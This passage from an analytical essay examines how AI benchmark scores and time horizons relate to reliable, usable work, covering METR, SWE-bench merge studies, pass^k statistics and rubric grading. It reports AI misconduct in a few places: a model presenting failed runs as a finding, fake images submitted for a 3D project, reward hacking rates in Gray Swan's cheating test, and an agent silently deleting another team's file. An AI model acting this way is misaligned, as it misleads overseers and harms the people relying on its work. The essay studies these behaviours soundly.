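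Another objection is that METR's contractors lack the context that employees have about their own code, customers and colleagues. METR accepts this, and advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Forecasts that use an experienced employee's time instead will be too high. Suppose an experienced employee fixes a certain kind of bug in 30 minutes, but a newcomer needs two hours. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the employee's time gives a 75% chance of success and the newcomer's time gives 50%. A model with no information about the project is in the newcomer's position, so 50% is the better guess. Good notes on the project might raise the model's chance of success.

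Real work is also messier than the tasks in the suite, which have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. In its original paper on time horizons, METR found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks even within its own data. According to METR, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate a job made up of eight-hour tasks, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR also reports that performance falls substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

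Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the total effect of these differences with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. The 80% horizons expected from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in the OpenAI data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in the Google data. With b = 0.8, a factor of 33 would reduce an 80% chance of success to about 20%.

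METR had not published horizons for these models, so Naam relied on estimates extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which may explain some of the gap. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in content and grading, and some may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. So we can't conclude from Naam's ratios that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But a manager who extrapolated from METR's chart in the same way would have expected far too much of these models. Even if the extrapolation accounts for a factor of three, the remaining factor of 11 would still turn an 80% chance of success into about 37%.

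### How it compares with the chess curve

METR comes closest to meeting the condition about outcomes, out of the five conditions for the chess conversion. A program scores each attempt in the suite as a success or failure, and people check for cheating, so a success is nearly as definite as a win at chess.

Each model has only about a thousand attempts, while Stockfish's latest curve uses two million games. Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to end the same way, much as all the positions from one chess game share a result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, while METR's curve would imply about 60% if the attempts were independent. More attempts at the same tasks would therefore add little information.

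METR keeps conditions fairly constant across models and has tested the effect of changing them. When it moved to the expanded suite, it also replaced the software that runs its evaluations. On the old tasks, the new software reduced o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, both well within the intervals. On the new tasks, METR ran three models with both the old and new software, and each model's horizon differed by no more than three minutes. These differences are small compared with the 32-point gap between two coding models that vanished under another harness in tests by Bjarnason and colleagues. But a company using its own harness could still get very different results from METR's.

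METR also refits its curves, as Stockfish's developers do, and the numbers can change just as much. When METR moved to a new task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. With b = 0.8, that raises its chance of success on a two-hour task from 53% to 61%. METR also has trouble keeping up with new models. Running one model through the suite takes at least one to two weeks, and the best models outgrew the existing tasks while METR was still trying to add enough long ones.

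METR's curve most clearly fails the condition that the tasks in use should resemble those it was fitted to. The formula gives a reasonable first estimate of the average success rate on self-contained programming jobs of up to a few hours, with tests that settle whether the job is done. But for a task such as an afternoon of negotiating with a supplier, estimating how long a person would take barely helps predict whether an AI system will succeed.

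## What does a success rate say about doing a task reliably?

On METR's 2025 curve, GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours and 17 minutes. This average could mean that GPT-5 has a 50% chance on every such task, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the rest. In the first case, it would be of little use to a company that needs the same report every morning. In the second, the company could permanently hand over half of its reports once it had found out which ones GPT-5 can complete.

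### Four tries at the same task

GPT-5's real results fall between these extremes, since METR found them split about evenly between tasks always solved, never solved and sometimes solved. The following table shows what each possibility would mean for four attempts at the same task, assuming that the mixed tasks are coin flips:

| How the 50% comes about | Succeeds all four times | Succeeds at least once |
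|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin flip | 6% | 94% |
| Half always work, half never do | 50% | 50% |
| A third always work, a third never do, a third are coin flips | 35% | 65% |

The 35% is probably too high, because "always" refers to only about six attempts per task. A system with a 90% chance of solving a task will solve it six times in a row 53% of the time. If GPT-5's true chance is 90% on the tasks it always solved, its chance of four successes drops from 35% to 24%.

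Even one success is informative when tasks differ this much. If every attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success, a task that worked yesterday would still have a 50% chance of working today. With METR's three groups, the chance is 83%.

### The pass^k measure

Pass^k is the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts at the same task. For a task with success probability p, it equals p^k, and a benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks. A benchmark's pass^k can't be calculated from its average score alone, since all three rows of the table have the same average score but different values of pass^k.

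Evaluators estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard method, which is to calculate the fraction of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no failures. If a system succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%. The simpler calculation, (6/8)^4, gives 32%, but this calculation overestimates pass^4 on average.

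*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) measured pass^3, the share of tasks a model solves in all three of three attempts, for 24 models on 750 tasks that require outside tools, such as databases and web services. Scores ranged from 7% to 51%. The strongest models scored 7 to 8 points higher on single attempts, with the leader at about 58%. If the leader had a 58% chance of solving every task, its pass^3 would have been about 20%, not 51%, so it must have solved many tasks nearly every time and failed many others nearly every time.

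Some of the consistent failures come from the benchmark. It replays recorded responses from the tools, so a model that takes an entirely new approach gets an error. On 104 tasks, even the reference solution did not reliably meet the requirements, and leaving those tasks out raised every model's score by about six points.

Requiring repeated success also shortens time horizons, though by less than one might expect. Merlet Echavarría calculated from METR's data that the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon (cited in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). For GPT-5, that length would be about an hour. If all tasks of the same length had been equally hard for GPT-5, METR's curve would put it at only 18 minutes.

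### From an average to a distribution

Milletarì and Kundu describe reliability with the distribution of a system's success probabilities across tasks instead of a single average. The distribution's mean is the ordinary success rate, and its variance, τ², measures how much the success probability differs between tasks. In one of their examples, a system has a 20% chance of success on one task, which makes up three-quarters of the work, and an 80% chance on another, which makes up the rest. Its success rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. Its pass^4, the chance that four attempts at the same task all succeed, is about 10%, compared with 1.5% for a system that has a 35% chance on every task.

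Nobody can observe these probabilities directly. Evaluators see only results such as three successes in four attempts, and luck makes those results more spread out than the true probabilities. If every task were a coin flip, a benchmark with four attempts per task would still show one task in eight as all successes or all failures. For N attempts per task, the relationship is:

variance of observed success rates = τ² + average of p(1 − p)/N

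The last term is the variance due to luck. Evaluators can estimate it from the results and subtract it from the observed variance to get τ². If every task has a 50% chance of success and is attempted four times, the observed variance is 0.25/4, or 0.0625, and all of it is luck. If half the tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, the observed variance is 0.25, which comes entirely from differences between tasks.

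Dividing the observed variance by the number of tasks gives the squared standard error of the average score. Milletarì and Kundu simulate a benchmark with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, on which the system averages 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, and most of it would remain even after thousands of attempts at the same 20 tasks.

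The statistics behind this are mostly standard, and Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge that more attempts can't make up for an unrepresentative task mix. But the framework shows differences that an average hides. They apply it to Qwen-3.8-27B, an AI model, before and after extra training by reinforcement learning. On simulated banking support, the model's average rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Its observed success rate rose on 69 of the 104 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7. Some of the declines are probably luck, but a bank that mostly needed the tasks that really got worse would have been better off with the lower-scoring version.

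### Long tasks as chains of steps

Tasks differ partly because some require more steps. Across the 24 models that Kamiński and colleagues tested, pass^3 averaged 39% on tasks with a chain of one or two tools, 23% with three or four, and 13% with five or more.

A simple model of this decline assumes that a task has n steps and that the system must get every one of them right. If each step has an independent chance s of success, the whole task has a chance of s^n. If the steps also take a person equally long, n is proportional to the task's length t, and every extra minute multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. Let h be the length at which that chance is one half. A task of length 2h then has a chance of one quarter, a task of length 3h has a chance of one eighth, and in general:

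P = 2^(−t/h)

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed this model for METR's data. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so h is the agent's half-life, measured in human working time. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the good fit as a hint that agents rarely recover from their mistakes, so one failed step is enough to ruin the task.

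Some later evidence supports a constant failure rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 attempts at tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type, the exponential decay that a constant failure rate produces fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, success followed a threshold pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some critical length.

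METR's data fit a constant failure rate less well. If the rate were constant, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. People's results don't fit a constant rate either. Ord noted that people succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time.

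### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out. It can be written with one more parameter than Ord's formula:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model. Ord puts Hamilton's estimates at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and concludes that agents' failure rates decline during a task.

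Zhao shows that this conclusion does not follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have a half-life of eight hours, with a constant failure rate in each group. Across both groups, 27% of attempts fail in the first half hour. Of the attempts still going after three and a half hours, only 5% fail in the next half hour, because nearly all of them are at the easier tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

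Repeated attempts can distinguish these explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar task twice as long. The 50% horizon for two successes in a row should therefore be half the ordinary horizon, however much tasks differ in difficulty. It should be less than half if the failure rate falls during a task, and more than half if it rises. Zhao estimates that it is 83% of the ordinary horizon for GPT-5 on METR's original suite, with a 95% interval from 72% to 92%.

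This suggests that GPT-5's failure rate rises during a task, and Zhao found the same for the four other leading models on that suite. On the newer suite, the result holds for nine of ten leading models across all tasks, but for none across only the tasks that people were timed on. The method also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard as short ones. Zhao adds that difficulty may grow faster than human time, without any change in the failure rate as an agent works. So the evidence for a rising rate is weak, but there is no good evidence for a falling one.

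### The hardest step

Jacob Hilton explains the decline differently in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. He assumes that only the hardest step in a task matters. A longer task has more steps, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one.

In Hilton's model, the task draws a number of random values in proportion to its length, and the AI model draws a number that reflects its ability. The AI model succeeds if the largest value of all is one of its own. Since every value is equally likely to be the largest, a model with m draws facing a task with n draws succeeds with probability m/(m + n). If h is the task length at which m and n are equal, then n/m equals t/h, and:

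P = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's logistic curve with a steepness b of exactly 1. Hilton checked the prediction against METR's early data, where b ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 across 14 AI models. Errors in the human times flatten the curve, so values a little below 1 are expected. The prediction has held up less well for newer models. In Zhao's fits for ten leading models on the newer suite, b ranges from 0.61 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 1.01.

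Hilton accepts that Ord's explanation ignores recovery from small errors and that his own ignores failures on the easier steps. Ord replied that it would be more natural to model agents as facing steps of varying difficulty one after another, and described the constant rate as a null hypothesis that better models would eventually outperform.

### Where the curves part

For many purposes, the choice between these curves hardly matters. The table below applies all four to GPT-5's 2025 figures. Each curve gives a 50% chance of success on a 137-minute task. The logistic and Weibull curves also match GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes b about 0.81 and k about 0.67.

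| Curve | Chance on a 90-minute task | Chance on a 3-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 63% | 40% | 44 min | 2 min |
| Hilton's curve | 60% | 43% | 34 min | 1 min 23 s |
| METR's logistic curve | 58% | 44% | 25 min | 29 s |
| Weibull curve | 59% | 44% | 25 min | 14 s |

The curves' predictions differ by at most five points for 90-minute tasks and for three-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of eight. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon on METR's curve is 137 × (1/99)^(1/0.815) = 0.49 minutes. For a thousand one-minute jobs, the constant-rate curve predicts about 5 failures, Hilton's 7, METR's 18 and the Weibull 26.

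The half-minute figure is uncertain even if METR's type of curve is right. Zhao's fit to results from the same suite gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 121 minutes and a b of 1.11, which puts its 99% horizon at almost two minutes. If GPT-5 instead fails 0.5% of even the easiest tasks, as in one of the curves METR tried, the 99% horizon drops from 29 seconds to 12, and a 99.9% horizon doesn't exist. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's when both are fitted to the data. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

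METR doesn't publish 99% horizons for similar reasons. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent tasks without a failure, and METR's whole suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. If one task in every hundred were impossible, even a flawless system would score only 99%. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, but their current length can't be worked out from their growth rate.

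### Checking and retrying

A system with a modest success rate can still be dependable if someone notices its failures and lets it try again. If a task has success probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the table of four attempts, retrying raises the chance of success from 50% to 94% when every task has a 50% chance of success, and to 65% with METR's three groups. Retrying has no effect when the system always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half.

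The value of a score gap can depend on whether failures are easy to spot. The extra training raised Qwen-3.8-27B's average score in all five types of business that Milletarì and Kundu examined. But when both versions had five tries, the overall difference between them was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 tries it almost vanished. The training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes complete. A company that acts on the first answer gets the full benefit of the higher score, while one that can recognise failures and retry mostly just needs fewer attempts.

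Checking partway through a long task helps more than checking at the end. A task with a 50% chance of success and a constant failure rate can be divided into ten equal steps, each with a 93.3% chance of success. If a perfect check follows every step and the system may redo each failed step once, the chance of completing the task rises to 96%, with about 7% more work. Redoing the whole task once after a failure raises it to only 75%, with about 50% more work.

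That calculation assumes that a fresh start is no riskier than carrying on. If the failure rate fell during a task, as in the Weibull curve with k at 0.67, each step begun afresh would have only an 86% chance of success. Ten such steps in a row would succeed 22% of the time without checks, and 82% of the time with checks and one retry per step. Retries will not help if the task contains a step that the system can never do.

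Real checks also miss some failures. Suppose a check catches 90% of failures and never rejects good work. If the system retries a task it gets right half the time until the check accepts an answer, the accepted answer is right 91% of the time. But on a task the system can never do, each try has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted, so the check accepts one within four tries 34% of the time.

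## Does passing the test mean the work is usable?

In chess, the curve is fitted to the results players care about. On SWE-bench Verified, a fix only has to pass the project's tests. In practice, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code) also reads each proposed change, or patch, and decides whether to merge it into the official version. The benchmark score estimates the chance that a patch passes the tests, which can be much higher than the chance that a maintainer would merge it.

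### What maintainers reject

METR first compared the two standards in 2025, with a model that is now long outdated. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours for each on average. The model passed their tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its solutions in full, including 4 that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. They found these faults:

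| Fault | In the 11 that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Solutions that passed the tests were much more likely to work, but hardly better in any other way. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. None of the four solutions was acceptable, but with a sample that small, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 53%.

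For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, drawn from three of its projects. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review slightly easier to pass than a real one.

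Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the five models' pass rate across the issues was about 56%. The share that the maintainers would have merged was about 21%, on average 34.9 points lower, so they accepted roughly 38% of the patches that passed.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing that the projects had already merged them, and accepted only 68%. Many of the rejections must have been over small matters, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. To account for the rejected human patches, METR divides the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, which reduces the average gap between tests and maintainers from 34.9 points to 24.2. The adjusted gap is better for comparing AI with human work, but a developer who wants to know whether a maintainer will accept a particular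 patch needs the unadjusted one.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting AI patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did notably worse than the Claude models on code quality. The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, to 43 for pytest, a testing tool. A discount measured in one project could therefore be badly wrong in another.

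METR also fitted time horizons to both sets of verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

### From a pass rate to a usable rate

Work can be usable whether or not it passes the test, so the chance of getting usable work has two parts:

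P(usable) = P(pass) × P(usable given pass) + P(fail) × P(usable given fail)

The second part matters when tests are too strict, as OpenAI found some of SWE-bench Verified's to be. METR showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found valid work for only one issue, or about 4%. That is weak evidence, since METR did not choose these patches at random and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. With the 4% figure, the formula gives:

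0.56 × 38% + 0.44 × 4% ≈ 23%

Suppose system A passes 80% of its tasks and system B passes 85%. If 38% of passed work and 4% of failed work is usable for both systems, the gap in usable work is the score gap multiplied by the difference between those rates, 0.34. The five-point lead therefore shrinks to 1.7 points. In log-odds, it shrinks from 0.35 to 0.08. The lead would vanish if failed work were as likely to be usable as passed work, because the grader's verdict would then carry no information about usability.

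The lead can also vanish, or reverse, when users accept different shares of the two systems' passing work. In this table, 4% of failed work is usable for both systems:

| Usable given pass, A | Usable given pass, B | Usable work, A | Usable work, B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 38% | 31.2% | 32.9% | +1.7 points |
| 50% | 47% | 40.8% | 40.6% | −0.2 points |
| 50% | 40% | 40.8% | 34.6% | −6.2 points |
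| 40% | 50% | 32.8% | 43.1% | +10.3 points |

A three-point difference in acceptance rate is enough to cancel a five-point lead in the score. Few evaluations could detect a difference that small. METR's maintainers reviewed about 60 passing patches for each of the newer models, and at that sample size the difference between two acceptance rates has a standard error of about 9 points. Reducing the margin of error to three points would take over 2,000 reviewed patches per system.

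In METR's data, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests with 60 patches and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Opus 4 than from Sonnet. Most of Opus 4's improvement came from replacing patches that failed the tests with patches that passed but were still badly written. The maintainers' decisions may also reverse the ranking of GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5's time horizon was longer based on the tests (39 minutes against 31) but shorter based on the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes against 6), although horizons this short are very uncertain.

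One possible cause is that developers increasingly train models with automatic graders, as METR pointed out in 2025. Qualities that a program can check could then improve faster than those it can't. If so, the share of passing work that people accept would fall as scores rise, and a conversion fitted to older models would overestimate newer ones. METR's merge study gives only weak support for this. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference was much smaller among models that had been the best available at their release.

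### What a round of feedback might change

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of producing mergeable code. The models had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. The human patches in the study were final versions that projects had already merged, so even the 68% comparison favours people. Better instructions to the models might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

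This is a good objection to reading the 38% as a limit on what AI can do. If one round of comments let a model repair half of the passing patches that the maintainers rejected, acceptance would rise from 38% to 69%, about the same as for the human patches. But METR's study did not include a second round, so nobody knows whether half is realistic. Complaints about badly named variables are easier to act on than complaints that a fix doesn't work.

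Feedback could also make a score gap worth more or less. If it raised acceptance of passing work to 90% and left acceptance of failed work at 4%, a five-point lead in the score would produce 4.3 points more usable work. If feedback also made half of the failed patches usable, the same lead would produce only two points more, because reviewers' comments would often help fix the weaker system's extra failures.

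Some indirect evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. At the benchmark's release in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on these later results, a second agent reviewed the work by playing a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out.

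The Center for AI Safety credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. But the loop and newer models were introduced together, so we can't tell from the scores how much the loop contributed. Fable 5's lead is also hard to interpret because it had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other two models had $50.

### When the work has no tests

Much office work has no equivalent of a test suite, so someone has to judge each result by hand. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief*. The graders used a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score is the percentage of them it met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried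 to automate Epoch* that only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

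The October leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had shown the opposite pattern. Both averaged 65% on Epoch's work, although Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put them two points apart on the index:

| Round | Model | Index value | Average on Epoch's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
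| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly tied | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied | 82% |

Predictions based on the index would have given OpenAI's model a small lead on Epoch's tasks in October and shown no gap in November. With so few tasks, luck could explain part of the 17 points, but the index clearly omits something that matters for this work, even though it combines dozens of benchmarks.

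The result also doesn't mean Fable 5.2 is the better choice for every office. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks from fields including finance, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering.

Most failures on Epoch's tasks were failures of judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. In November, models doing research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. The best result was on a data centre analysis,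 where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not an employee.

A rubric score is not a success probability. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but both completed 0% of the tasks to the required standard. The 17 points describe how much was left to fix. To see how such a score might relate to finished work, suppose that each task has 20 requirements and that a model's chance of meeting each one is the same and independent of the others:

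| Share of requirements met | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Going from 65% to 82% adds about two points to the chance of a finished task, while going from 95% to 99% adds 46 points. Like Stockfish's curve, this one is nearly flat over a long range and then rises steeply. Real requirements are not independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models earn many of their points on the easier ones. The last few requirements may therefore take longer to meet than the table implies.

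Epoch AI's choice of tasks also partly explains why none were finished. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. An evaluation that drops tasks once AI masters them can't measure the share of a job that AI can do.

### Writing the user's standard into the grader

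If tests miss what maintainers care about, one remedy is to have maintainers write the grading rules. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, did this for a benchmark called FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They specified which faults would stop them from merging a solution. Any solution with such a fault scores zero, and the rest earn a weighted score for qualities such as style and test coverage. Cognition reports that this grading passes bad solutions less often than SWE-Bench Pro does, with an 81% lower false positive rate.

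Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raises the standard again. Its tasks have 43% more of these blocking criteria, come from 55% more projects, and demand more thoroughness. If the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code, for example, the solution has to fix both. The scores changed as follows:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
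| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28, and SWE-2 went from leading Grok 4.7 by 2.4 points to trailing it by 4.7. Stricter grading may have caused these changes, but the tasks were also different and larger, so the effect of the grading can't be isolated from the scores.

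Even here, the headline score isn't the chance that a maintainer would merge the work. Solutions with a blocking fault get zero and the others can lose points, so the score can't be higher than the share of solutions without a blocking fault. If those solutions earned 90% of the available points on average, Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% would mean that about 51% of its solutions had no blocking fault. FrontierCode 1.0 reported this pass rate separately, and the pass rate is more useful than the score for estimating the probability of real-world success.

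Written criteria also remove the disagreement among reviewers that led METR's maintainers to reject almost a third of the human patches. That makes the benchmark more consistent, but a reviewer on a real project may still object to something nobody wrote down.

An AI judge is cheaper than a human one, but so far it has worked badly on the Remote Labor Index. 新智元 reports that an automated judge calibrated on older models overestimated the success rate of GPT-5.5 almost threefold (nearly 19% of projects instead of 6.3%) and that of Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, though it still ranked the models roughly correctly. On one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry.

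### Passing by cheating

Fake images are an example of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the grader without doing the job. How often this happens varies greatly between systems. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scoring program, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

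| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate here but trailed Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks, so honesty and work quality need to be measured separately.

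These rates are shares of all runs in Gray Swan's scenarios, but the formula needs the share of passes on the user's own tasks that involved cheating, so they can't be used in it directly. They do show how large the effect could be. Suppose that system A passes 80% of its tasks and cheats in 0.8% of those passes, while system B passes 85% and cheats in 8%. Without cheating, A passes 79.4% of the tasks and B passes 78.2%. If work obtained by cheating is useless, B's five-point lead becomes a 1.2-point deficit. On one set of security tasks, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found an average pass rate of 41.5%, which dropped to 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating.

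The formula also treats all unusable work alike, although some of it does far more harm than leaving the task unfinished. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

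## Do higher scores bring better results when people use the systems?

A careful reviewer can establish that an AI system's work is usable, but not that it helped anyone. A company may have few tasks that the system does well, or its staff may spend longer checking the work than they would have spent doing the work themselves. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices change as models improve. Researchers therefore have to study the people as well as the models to find out how much a score gap affects results in use.

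### Benchmarks and the jobs people do

In the office example in the first section, a five-point lead became a five-point deficit because the office's task mix differed from the benchmark's. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared the task mix of 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks, with that of the US economy. The researchers took a varied sample of 10,288 tasks and had GPT-5 match each one to entries in O\*NET, a US government database that describes the work in 1,016 occupations. People checked 90 of the matches by hand, and the agreement rate was about 90%.

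Most of the benchmark tasks turned out to be programming and related work. Computer and mathematical jobs make up only 7.6% of US employment. Other fields also consist mostly of work at a computer but hardly appear in benchmarks:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

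The legal share is about 58 examples across all 43 benchmarks. If a system succeeded on half of them, the standard error of its score would be 6.6 points, so a law firm that reweighted the results to its own task mix would be relying on very little data.

Benchmarks also concentrate on two of the 41 skills in the study, getting information and working with computers. Weighted by their importance in each job, these skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. The benchmarks barely test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

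Even a task from the right field can be much simpler than the real work. A benchmark task in accounting might supply a complete set of invoices, while an accountant would first have to find out who has the missing ones. About 27% of the tasks need only one skill, and only 8.5% draw on more than three fields. Wang and colleagues also found that agents' success rates drop sharply as tasks involve more steps, even in software engineering, where agents have had the most attention.

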